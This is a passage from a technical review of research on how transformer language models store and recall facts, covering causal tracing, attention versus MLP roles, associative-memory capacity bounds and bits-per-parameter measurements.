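*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that causal tracing assesses an internal state almost entirely by its effect on the output, not by the information it contains. This limits what the method can show about storage. The vector at "Needle" might already include "Seattle", or it might be just a clear representation of the building, which later layers need to find the city.

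### Enrichment, relation, extraction

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, examined what the subject's vector contains and how the model extracts the answer from it. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". They describe recall in three stages.

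In the first stage, the model adds information about the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to this vector and took the 50 highest-scoring words. Leaving out common words, they measured what share of these appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose through the layers to almost 50 percent. In GPT-2 XL, the best of the subject's original token embeddings reached only 19.3 percent on average. For "Iron Man", the top 50 words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

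To find out which layers add words related to the subject, Geva and colleagues set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. In GPT-2 XL, the share of related words fell by about 88 percent without the early MLP layers, but by less than 30 percent without the attention layers. This is good evidence that early MLP layers add most of the related words, but the measure counts related words rather than facts. The list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, contains "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

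In the second stage, information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt. Only attention can move information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked it selectively. They stopped the last position from attending to chosen words in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL and five of GPT-J, by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. Blocking the words outside the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 35 to 45 percent. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60 percent. This second effect peaked in later layers than the first, whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt.

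In the third stage, attention extracts the answer from the enriched subject, rather than delivering the subject's vector unchanged and leaving a later MLP layer to pick out the answer. Geva and colleagues checked this by applying the unembedding matrix to each layer's attention and MLP updates at the last position. In GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the top word of at least one attention update for 68.2 percent of the prompts, and of at least one MLP update for 31.3 percent. The attention figure fell to 30.2 percent when they blocked attention to the subject. It also fell by up to half when they replaced the subject's vectors with versions from early layers, so extraction depends on enrichment.

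In the subject's vector, the answer had an average rank of about 1,000, and the attention update moved it to first place, so the attention layers do more than copy the subject's top word. This suggests that later layers often select one attribute from a vector that already contains many. But MLP layers can also perform the last step, as they did for nearly a third of these prompts, and as one did in GPT-2 Medium when it turned "Poland" into "Warsaw".

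### Answers as sums of partial contributions

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that the third stage in Pythia-2.8B, an open model, is a looser process than a single component that uses both subject and relation to pick the right answer. They used 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". An attention head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so they could split it into a part from the subject and a part from the relation, and compute which words each part promotes.

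Some attention heads read almost entirely from the subject and promote its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. One of them promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan even if the prompt is about his country. Other heads read almost entirely from the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of countries, without promoting the correct one more than the rest. Mixed heads do both. The MLP layers at the last position promote many countries or many sports at once, much like the relation heads.

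None of these contributions has to be sufficient by itself. Suppose that the heads reading from "Colosseum" add 1 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and the heads reading from "country" add 1 to "Italy", "Albania" and "Greece". "Italy" then scores 2 and the other three words score 1 each, so "Italy" ranks first without any neuron that detects the combination of "Colosseum" and "country". The model's actual ranking for this prompt shows traces of both contributions, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

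Chughtai and colleagues attributed 18 percent of the answer's score to subject heads, 24 percent to relation heads, 27 percent to mixed heads and 30 percent to MLP layers. These shares leave out some components that lowered the score. They also removed each group's direct contribution to the output, one group at a time. The model's loss, which is high when the correct answer has a low probability, rose for every relation they report, but the amounts varied widely. Removing the subject heads raised the loss by 250 percent for countries but only 17 percent for sports.

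These figures cover only what each component adds directly to the final scores. They leave out the early MLP layers' indirect role in enriching the subject, so the 30 percent is not an estimate of how much of the fact the MLP layers hold. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the types of head are somewhat arbitrary, and the heads' roles seem to change with model size. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, relation heads often favoured the correct answer. For one such head, the researchers found that attention had already copied information about the subject to the words of the relation. When they blocked this copying, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete.

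### How many early layers does a fact need?

Geva and colleagues zeroed ten layers at a time, so their results don't show how many of those layers a particular fact requires. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest set of blocks that must process the subject before the model can answer (*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, 2026). A block is an attention layer together with its MLP layer, and blocks are numbered from 0. They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

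The method uses two operations. The first, called lock, copies the subject's vectors from a chosen block into all higher blocks, so that the model stops processing the subject there but processes the rest of the prompt as normal. The earliest block at which the subject can be locked and the model still answers correctly is where the necessary processing of the subject ends. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", locking at an early block led to a useless continuation such as "The". Block 9 was the first that gave "German".

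The second operation, isolate, tests whether the model can skip some of the blocks before that point. It passes the subject's vectors directly from one chosen block to the next. In the skipped blocks, it inserts vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the model answers "English". If Merkel's vectors remained there, the model could still get information from them, because attention at later words can draw on the subject's position in every block.

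A greedy search then looks for the longest possible jumps. In the Merkel example, Hochman and colleagues fed the original embeddings of her name into block 5, and the model produced "English", so the jump had skipped a necessary step. A jump to block 4 produced "German", so block 4 became the first step of the path. From the output of block 4, the longest successful jump was to block 8. The search stops when it reaches block 9, or earlier if locking the latest output is already enough. At every step, the model must produce the right answer both with the higher blocks running normally and with the subject locked after block 9.

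Hochman and colleagues looked for alternatives by repeating the search without this upper limit, so a path could continue into much deeper blocks. The table shows the averages for both searches.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Last block of the main path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Length of the main path, counting the embedding as a step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Main paths that skip at least one block | 33.1% | 78.6% |
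| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Last block of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Length of the alternative path, counting the embedding as a step | 9.47 | 10.47 |

Recalling most facts therefore takes several blocks. The evidence that main paths skip blocks is weaker in Llama than in Qwen. Excluding the embedding, the main path in Llama uses an average of 4.9 of the 5.6 blocks up to its end, compared with 7 of 9 in Qwen.

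The alternative paths show that deeper blocks can also process a subject into a usable form. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could combine the beginning of the main path with the end of the alternative one. But they do not know whether the models normally use these deeper paths, or whether they are leftovers from training that work only under intervention. The location of the alternative paths also depends on the method. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped blocks with Merkel's most recent vector instead of Gates's vectors, the main paths hardly changed in length, but the alternative paths ended about three to four blocks later.

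Attention evidently moves some information about the subject to later words before the subject is fully enriched. In another test, Hochman and colleagues gave the higher blocks only the final vector of the main path and replaced the subject's vectors in all earlier blocks with those of another subject. Llama then failed on 44.5 percent of the facts and Qwen on 56 percent. In about 15 percent of all paths, the correct information had to leave the subject's position in block 0, which is surprisingly early if the model still has to retrieve the answer.

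Hochman and colleagues conclude that the usual view that facts are stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading". Their results are evidence against each fact having a single location. But they acknowledge that a block on the path may retrieve part of the answer, prepare the subject for retrieval or convert the result into a form that later layers can use. A path of five blocks could therefore include one block that holds the fact and four that do other necessary work. Because they always moved whole blocks, their paths also do not show how the work divides between attention and MLP layers.

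### Attention in the earliest layers

The first causal tracing experiments showed signs that early attention layers play a role in recalling facts. Meng and colleagues found that attention at the last subject token had a more visible effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that the attention weights in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX might store more of the facts, or that these models, which have fewer layers, might have to gather the parts of the subject's name within one or two layers.

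*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that the models recalled correctly. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had the largest effect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest effect came from restoring early attention outputs. A DeepSeek model built on Qwen showed Qwen's pattern, while one built on Llama resembled Llama. The number of layers can't fully explain this difference, because some models with few layers, such as GPT-2 Small, showed no clear effect of attention.

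A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the subject's vector but kept the output of one layer in its corrupted state, choosing the attention or MLP layer where the effects were most concentrated. This is how much of the restored vector's effect disappeared:

| Model | MLP layer corrupted | Attention layer corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
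| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | 0% |

By this measure, the MLP layer mattered far more than attention in all four models, and attention mattered least in the two Qwen-type models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can take another route when one attention layer is removed. So they also zeroed five consecutive layers at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the Qwen-type models, the count dropped sharply without the early attention layers, which they took as confirmation that these models store many of their facts in attention.

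The evidence doesn't establish that conclusion, because information may well have other routes without the layers containing facts. The division between model families is also less clear-cut than the main comparison suggests. Restoring MLP outputs had a substantial effect in the larger Qwen models too. Llama-3.2-3B was sensitive to losing early attention, whereas Llama-3.1-8B was more sensitive to losing early MLP layers. Choe and colleagues compared the models' MLP width, number of attention heads, type of attention and vocabulary, but none of these explained the differences.

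A separate study of Qwen2.5-7B gives attention a smaller share. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, traced 1,000 prompts and found a strong effect of the middle MLP layers at the last subject token, much as in GPT-2 XL. Attention had its strongest effect in about layers 1 to 5, at both the middle and last tokens of the subject. To decide how strongly to edit each type of layer, they added up the effects of all layers of that type:

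attention's share = attention effects / (attention effects + MLP effects)

Based on these measurements, they set attention's share to 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.1 for Mistral-7B. So attention seems to matter more in Qwen, but the MLP layers account for most of the total in both models.

The two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Choe and colleagues emphasise where the effect is most concentrated, and it can peak sharply in a few attention layers even if many MLP layers together have a larger effect. The studies also report results for models of different sizes, and Choe and colleagues' findings vary with size. Both support an important role for early attention in Qwen models. Liu and colleagues call attention a memory for facts, but they also describe it as a filter and router, and their tracing results fit either description. Elsewhere the evidence still favours MLP layers.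 For example, ablations in *Look Before You Leap* (2026) linked factual words more strongly to MLP layers than to attention.

### Storing a fact and transporting it

Removing a layer or restoring its output can't show which of these roles it has. Consider two imaginary models that both correctly give Merkel's mother tongue. In the first, an early attention head copies information about "Angela" to the position of "Merkel", and an MLP layer links the full name to "German". In the second, the head's own weights turn "Merkel" into a direction that promotes "German". Zeroing the head removes the answer in both models, and restoring its normal output in a corrupted run brings the answer back in both, although only the second head stores the fact. An early MLP layer that only helps to recognise the subject could be mistaken for one that stores the fact in the same way.

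The difference between storage and transport is easiest to see with a fact that can't be in the weights. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt states that the user's dog is called Pepper and then asks for the dog's name. The experimenters ran a second version with the name Rocky and replaced the vectors at one position with those from the Pepper version. Replacing the vectors at the dog's name, up to the late layers, recovered the entire difference between the two answers, while replacing those at "dog" in the question recovered none of it. The vectors at the name had this effect even though the model had never learned the fact and only had to carry the name from one part of the prompt to another.

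If early attention only assembles names from several tokens, it should matter much less for single-token subjects. Choe and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with such subjects, and early attention remained prominent in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This result weakens the simplest version of the transport explanation, but attention could still bring in earlier words of the prompt or transform the subject's own vector in a way that prepares it for the MLP layers.

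Testing attention and MLP layers together can show how their effects combine, but it doesn't settle the matter either. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports an effect of 0.238 from restoring the first attention layer, 0.781 from restoring MLP layers 1 to 8, and 0.943 from restoring all of them. The paper interprets this as a sign that the MLP layers retrieve facts using what attention supplies. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) gives a formula for checking whether one component's effect depends on another. With effects measured from the corrupted run, it reduces to

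interaction = joint effect − attention effect − MLP effect

Here the result is 0.943 − 0.238 − 0.781 = −0.076, so the two effects are nearly additive, which is weak evidence of dependence. But the restored MLP outputs come from a clean run in which attention worked normally, so they may already include much of what attention contributed. The MLP layers could therefore rely heavily on attention even though the interaction is small.

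To show that attention stores facts, researchers need evidence about its weights. Proofs and small training experiments show that attention matrices can hold associations. Geva and colleagues looked for such associations in trained models. They took the fixed matrix that each head uses to transform what it reads, applied it to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and checked whether the correct answer was among the ten highest-scoring words. Among cases where an attention update had the answer as its top word, at least one head passed this test in 30.2 percent of cases for GPT-2 XL and 39.3 percent for GPT-J.

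This is better evidence of storage than a drop in accuracy, because the link between subject and answer comes from the head's weights and the token embeddings alone. But it is an approximation, because a head in a running model reads the enriched vector, not the original embedding. In GPT-2 XL, the links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model, so they provide little evidence about the early attention layers that stand out in Qwen.

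*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) tests this more directly, using two copies of a model, one of them further trained on invented facts. While the original copy processes a prompt, the method temporarily replaces the weights of chosen components with those from the other copy, at chosen tokens only. The original was not trained on these facts, so if it answered correctly with only its attention weights replaced, the information would have to come from what those weights learned. Attention could not simply be moving the information from the original MLP layers, because they would not contain it. The method only tests facts learned in this further training, and small models trained on synthetic data may store them differently from facts that appear many times in a large model's original training data.

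## How many facts can an MLP hold, and why does efficient storage spread them over many neurons?

Experiments have to decide where a particular model keeps its facts, but the mathematics of storage is the same for attention matrices and MLP matrices. Any of them can work as an associative memory, which returns a stored value vector when given its key vector. For a fact, the key k represents the question and the value v represents the answer. The simplest design goes back to Teuvo Kohonen's work in 1972 and adds up one product for each of N facts:

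W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_N k_Nᵀ

Each product is a whole matrix. Its entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of the value times the b-th number of the key. Multiplying W by a query x gives

Wx = (k₁·x) v₁ + (k₂·x) v₂ + … + (k_N·x) v_N

The output Wx is therefore a sum of all the stored value vectors, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. The memory's answer is the value vector that has the largest dot product with Wx. If all keys are unit vectors at right angles, querying with one of them returns only its own value vector. But d dimensions have room for only d such keys, so a memory for more than d facts needs keys that overlap.

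### Three facts in a two-by-two matrix

Suppose that a memory with d = 2 has to store the capitals of France, Japan and Kenya. The keys can be unit vectors 120 degrees apart, which gives each pair a dot product of −0.5:

France = (0.71, 0.71), Japan = (−0.97, 0.26), Kenya = (0.26, −0.97)

The answers can use the same directions in a different order:

Paris = (−0.97, 0.26), Tokyo = (0.26, −0.97), Nairobi = (0.71, 0.71)

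Each fact then adds something to all four entries of W (the figures are rounded):

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | −0.68 | −0.68 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Japan → Tokyo | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| Kenya → Nairobi | 0.18 | −0.68 | 0.18 | −0.68 |
| W (sum) | −0.75 | −1.30 | 1.30 | −0.75 |

A query about France returns Paris − 0.5 Tokyo − 0.5 Nairobi. The score of Paris is its dot product with this sum. The fact about France contributes 1, which is the signal. The other two facts contribute (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 each, which is cross-talk, so Paris scores 1.5. Tokyo gets −0.5 from the fact about France, −0.5 from the fact about Japan and 0.25 from the fact about Kenya, so it scores −0.75. The other scores follow in the same way:

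| Query | Paris | Tokyo | Nairobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Japan | −0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Kenya | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |

The memory answers all three questions correctly, although it has only two dimensions. No entry of the matrix is used for only one fact. Setting the top-left entry to zero changes the scores of the three right answers from 1.5 each to 0.99, 1.31 and 1.64, but each is still the highest for its question.

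W could also be the second matrix of an MLP with two neurons. The keys are then the neurons' activations, and the columns of W are their output vectors. (ReLU neurons can't have negative activations like the ones here, but gated neurons can.) Of the three capitals, both neurons promote Paris most. Someone who read only each neuron's top word would find Paris twice and miss Tokyo and Nairobi, which appear only when one neuron is strongly negative.

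In this symmetrical example the cross-talk helps, but overlap can also make storage impossible. Suppose four keys point right, up, left and down, and four answers point in the same directions. The first and third keys are opposites, so any matrix turns them into opposite outputs. If the answer to the first is "right" and the answer to the third is "up", no two-by-two matrix can give both.

### How capacity grows with size

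Such failures are rare when the vectors are random and have many dimensions. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that a d × d matrix can then store about d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. If the keys must be at right angles to one another, the matrix can store only d facts.

A rough calculation shows where d² comes from. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. The signal for the right answer is 1. Each other fact adds a product of two such dot products, which is about 1/d in size. Since the signs are random, N of these contributions mostly cancel and leave cross-talk of about √N/d, which stays below 1 as long as N is below d². With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, typical cross-talk is 0.1. The logarithmic factors arise because the right answer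 must score higher than every wrong answer, including the one that cross-talk raises most.

This result assumes that every question has a different answer. If many questions share an answer, as when many countries have the same official language, their cross-talk adds up on that word, and the capacity of the matrix can fall to about d.

For an MLP with m neurons, Nichani and colleagues proved a capacity of about md facts, again up to logarithmic factors. The idea is to make similar keys look less similar. Give each neuron i a random input vector aᵢ and the output vector

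bᵢ = (1/m) [h(aᵢ·k₁) v₁ + h(aᵢ·k₂) v₂ + … + h(aᵢ·k_N) v_N]

where h is a particular polynomial of degree p. With enough neurons, and leaving out a constant factor, the layer's output is approximately

MLP(x) ≈ (k₁·x)^p v₁ + (k₂·x)^p v₂ + … + (k_N·x)^p v_N

This is the linear memory with each similarity raised to the power p. A perfect match stays at 1, but with p = 3, a similarity of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, which lets the memory hold far more facts before cross-talk obscures the correct answer. Each neuron's output vector is a mixture of all the answers, and every neuron takes part in recalling every fact.

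Nichani and colleagues trained small memories by gradient descent and found that the number of associations the memories could learn with 99 percent accuracy grew as predicted, with d² for matrices and md for MLPs. No other method can do much better, because N facts with M equally likely answers contain N log₂ M bits, and the weights have to store them. Some published constructions need only about √N parameters, but each parameter then needs about √N bits of precision, so the total number of bits is no smaller.

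The same paper shows that a transformer with one layer can store facts in its attention weights instead of its MLP. The task hides a subject token and a relation token among irrelevant ones. In the attention-only solution, attention adds every answer associated with the subject and every answer associated with the relation to the output, so only the right answer is added twice. Chughtai and colleagues observed a similar addition in Pythia-2.8B. In the solution that uses the MLP, attention passes on the sum of the subject and relation vectors, and the MLP looks up the answer.

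Trained models could store facts in either MLP or attention parameters. On a set of 32 subjects and 32 relations, Nichani and colleagues could replace MLP parameters with attention parameters and keep accuracy close to 100 percent, as long as attention stayed large enough to find the relevant tokens. This makes it plausible that the early attention layers of Qwen models store facts, but it does not show that they do.

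### Bits per parameter

The theorems give the rate at which capacity grows but not the constant, which researchers have to measure. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. Each person had a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, totaling 47.6 bits, and names add more.

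Partial knowledge also counts. There were 200 possible birth cities, so storing a person's city exactly is worth log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. Narrowing the choice to two equally likely cities leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it is worth 6.6 bits. The capacity ratio is the sum of these amounts over all people, divided by the number of trainable parameters.

When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the peak ratio was at least 2 bits per parameter regardless of the models' depth and width, and no model exceeded 2.3. With 100 presentations, the peak was about 1 bit. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut capacity by more than half. When useless text outweighed the biographies in the training data by seven to one, models that saw each fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much as they did without it. The 2-bit figure therefore describes favourable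 conditions, which rare facts in ordinary training data do not meet.

Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models with MLP layers a quarter of the usual size, and models with no MLP layers. After 1,000 presentations, both kinds stored about 2 bits per parameter. The models without MLP layers were smaller and so held fewer facts in total, but their remaining weights evidently stored facts just as efficiently. After 100 presentations, shrinking the MLP layers barely changed the number of bits per parameter, but removing them lowered it by a factor of more than 1.5. MLP layers may therefore help models learn facts from fewer repetitions. Their design matters too, since the gated variant lowered the number of bits per parameter by a factor of about 1.3 after 100 presentations.

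These results make it hard to argue that only MLP layers can store facts. But the models without MLP layers lacked them from the start of training, so their other weights had to store all the facts. A model that has MLP layers may use those other weights quite differently.

*How much can language models memorize?* gives a higher estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter. It covers hundreds of GPT-style models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, which learned random sequences with no patterns that could help predict one sequence from another. The difference from 2 bits is probably mostly due to what each study counts. A model that learns biographies needs some of its weights for grammar and sentence structure, which the 2-bit estimate doesn't count, and it has to link each attribute to a name. With random sequences, almost everything a model learns counts as memorised.

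Later measurements confirm that capacity per parameter is not constant. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter for small transformers that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. The highest measurement for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.00 bits per adapter parameter. It came from the largest dataset, so the adapter's true capacity may be higher.

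No one can count the bits of factual knowledge in a full-sized model this precisely, but a model's size predicts how many obscure facts it knows. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count, which explained 91 percent of the variation across 93 models. Newer models of a given size did not know significantly more than older ones. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number that run on each token, as one would expect if different experts hold different facts. But larger models often also train on more text, so size may not be the only reason they know more.

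### What one neuron per fact would cost

An MLP layer with d = 1,000 and m = 4,000 would hold 4,000 facts if each neuron stored one. But the layer has 8 million weights, which could hold 16 million bits at 2 bits each. If the answer to each fact is one of 50,000 equally likely options, a fact contains log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the layer could hold about a million facts, or some 250 per neuron. This is only an illustration, because the 2-bit rate applies to whole models rather than single MLP layers. Even a rate ten times lower, though, would leave room for about 25 facts per neuron.

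One neuron cannot store those facts on its own. Its activation can only scale or reverse its one output vector, so a neuron acting alone can favour at most two answers, one for each sign of the activation. To produce more answers, the layer has to combine neurons, so that the same neuron contributes to different answers depending on which others are active.

It is less clear how many neurons each fact must involve. Four thousand neurons form almost 8 million pairs, so each of a million facts could have its own pair. But in the construction by Nichani and colleagues, every fact involves all the neurons. Trained models may lie anywhere between these extremes.

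An MLP's memory can be easier to read if the MLP can be as large as needed. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a memory to simplify its proofs. All subjects, relations and answers have embeddings at right angles to one another. Each possible pair of a subject and an answer has its own three neurons, one of which recalls the answer. That neuron's input vector is the sum of the subject's embedding and the embeddings of all relations that link the pair, and its output vector is the answer's embedding.

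Each neuron squares its input. If both the subject and the relation match, the input is 2 and the activation is 4. If only one matches, the activation is 1. When the contributions from all neurons are added up, the right answer scores 4 and every other answer scores 2. It is easy to see what each neuron does, but with 1,000 subjects, 1,000 possible answers and ten relations, the layer needs 3 million neurons to store 10,000 facts. Huang and colleagues note that the memory can be far smaller if the embeddings are not at right angles, and that its size then grows almost in proportion to the number of facts.

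### Why a full memory is hard to use

If the query is exactly the stored key, the right answer only needs to score slightly higher than its competitors. Garcia and colleagues use the term decoding margin for the difference between the right answer's score and a competitor's. In the example with three capitals, it is 1.5 − (−0.75) = 2.25. They rewrite the MLP layer as an associative memory and then analyse how the margin depends on the MLP's size.

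Take F inputs x₁ to x_F and the outputs y₁ to y_F that the MLP gives for them. As long as the inputs are varied enough, the MLP's output for any input x is exactly

MLP(x) = (1/F) [K(x₁, x) y₁ + K(x₂, x) y₂ + … + K(x_F, x) y_F]

The kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing the neuron activations they produce, correcting for correlations between neurons. A memory built from such products is called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, which is where the paper *MLPs are Hebbians* gets its title. The identity holds for any sufficiently varied inputs, including ones unrelated to facts, so we can't use it to determine what a trained MLP has stored. It is useful because it lets us split the margin into signal and cross-talk.

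For fact i and a competing answer j, the margin of a kernel memory that stores keys k and values v is

margin = K(kᵢ, kᵢ) (vᵢ − vⱼ)·vᵢ + Σ K(k_t, kᵢ) (vᵢ − vⱼ)·v_t

where the sum runs over all other facts t. The first term is the signal and the sum is the cross-talk. In the example with three capitals, K is the ordinary dot product, the signal is 1.5 and the cross-talk is 0.75.

Garcia and colleagues then constructed a gated MLP in which K is approximately the squared dot product. Its input matrices are random, and a formula gives the output matrix directly from the facts. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, they proved that the smallest margin is at least

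1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where C is a constant. The margin stays positive if md grows in proportion to F log F. In terms of the number of parameters W, the capacity is therefore of order W / log W facts. The logarithm does not reflect waste, since a larger set of possible answers means that each fact contains more bits. The growth rate is the best possible if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits.

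Inside a transformer, attention supplies only noisy versions of the keys, and in Garcia and colleagues' experiments the largest error grew with the number of irrelevant tokens. An error in the query shifts all the scores, and the MLP still returns the correct answer only if the margin is larger than the shift. An MLP filled to its limit has margins close to zero, so it contains facts that the transformer cannot retrieve reliably. Wider margins reduce the number of facts that a layer of a given size can hold. Halving the cross-talk term for the same number of facts takes about four times as many parameters.

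Real embeddings are also less evenly spread than the theorem assumes. An MLP can hold fewer facts if the keys or answers are crowded together, and especially if facts with similar keys also have easily confused answers. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) measured how well an ideal output could separate each answer from its competitors. This measure predicted the size of MLP needed, explaining more than 97 percent of the variation for both constructed and trained MLPs.

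The output that recalls an answer need not resemble that answer's own vector. Suppose one answer's vector is (1, 0) and another's is (2, 0). If the MLP outputs (1, 0) to select the first answer, the first scores 1 but the second scores 2. If it outputs (−1, 0) instead, the scores are −1 and −2, so the first answer scores higher.

The constructions explain how an MLP could store facts efficiently, but trained MLPs store them more efficiently, in ways the constructions don't fully capture. The best construction by Garcia and colleagues, which fits its weights to the particular keys and values, still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as an MLP trained by gradient descent. When frozen MLPs had to work inside a one-layer transformer, it needed at most 3 times as many. Similar growth rates are weak evidence of a similar mechanism, because any efficient method must approach the same limit.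 The proofs rule out one neuron per fact as an efficient design, but they don't show how facts are arranged in a pretrained model with dozens of layers.

### Selecting an answer instead of looking it up

All these capacity results treat the keys as fixed labels that carry no information about the answers. But a language model also learns its embeddings, and a subject's vector could already contain the facts about it. This was one of the two explanations for why activating a single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B restores many facts about Obama. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) works out a version of this explanation for a one-layer transformer.

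In their construction, each subject's embedding contains one block of numbers for each relation, and the block encodes the answer. The MLP only has to select the right block. A neuron can do this with a simple gate, for example

ReLU(a + g − 1)

where a is a number between 0 and 1 from the block, and g is 1 if the prompt asks about that relation and 0 otherwise. The neuron passes a on if the relation matches and gives zero if it does not. It works for every subject, so it stores no facts at all.

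For N subjects and R relations, the embedding dimension and MLP width need to grow only in proportion to R log N. This is consistent with the limits on capacity because the total number of parameters is similar. The facts are now in the embedding table, which has a row for every subject.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether training finds this solution, using 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, with random answers. With learned embeddings, the model recalled all 65,536 facts perfectly using 128 dimensions. It needed 512 dimensions when the embeddings stayed at their random starting values and only the other weights were trained. At 12 bits per fact, the facts total almost 790,000 bits. The embedding table has about 524,000 numbers at 128 dimensions, so it could hold the facts at roughly 1.5 bits per number.

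The researchers then froze the trained MLP and replaced all the facts with new random ones. They calculated new subject embeddings that contained the new answers and ran the model without further training. It answered many of the new questions correctly, which it could not have done if the MLP had stored the original associations. This is the clearest evidence that the MLP had learned to select answers from the subject embeddings.

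The errors of models that were too small are also consistent with this. In 78 to 84 percent of these errors, the model gave an answer that was correct for the same subject but a different relation, compared with 0.37 percent expected by chance. Such errors were much less common in models with fixed embeddings and similar accuracy. When learned embeddings have too few dimensions, the blocks overlap and the MLP can't fully separate them.

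In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) also trained the embeddings and tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier studies did. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could perfectly learn sets of 45 to 49,920 random facts. The width it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They argue that earlier studies found capacity growing in proportion to the number of parameters because the models had too little training and tuning.

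That may explain part of the difference, but the studies also measure different things. The logarithmic result is about the model's width. The number of attention and MLP weights grows with the square of the width, while the embedding table grows with both the width and the number of entities. Allen-Zhu and Li divide the bits stored by the total number of trainable parameters. A model could therefore store many more facts than its attention and MLP weights would suggest and still stay within a few bits per parameter overall. Basareh and colleagues also found that models could store more facts if the facts followed rules, such as a relation always holding in both directions. Real facts often have such regularities, so estimates from random facts may understate how many a model can store.

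Pretrained models show some signs of the geometric arrangement. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the unembedding vector of an answer from the vector at the last token of the subject. In three models, the best layer's probes ranked the correct first token of the answer highest for 53 to 55 percent of established facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always choosing the most common answer. However, the causal tests covered only the small models.

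The probes worked best on vectors about three quarters of the way through the model, and much less well on the original embeddings. Many real names also consist of several tokens, so the embedding table has no row for "Angela Merkel" that could store her mother tongue. The layers of a full-sized model therefore have to supply much of the information in the subject's vector. Later layers may only select the answer, but the earlier layers that add it still need to store the association between the name and the fact. In GPT-2 XL, these earlier layers seem to be mostly MLP layers.

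## Why is a fact lookup so hard to read neuron by neuron?

If MLP layers link names to facts, the links must be somewhere in their weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, but superposition and the layer's nonlinearity make the weights hard to interpret. With superposition, one neuron can help represent many features. Because of the nonlinearity, a neuron's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each, so we can't split that response into a separate part for each feature.

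### How rare features share dimensions

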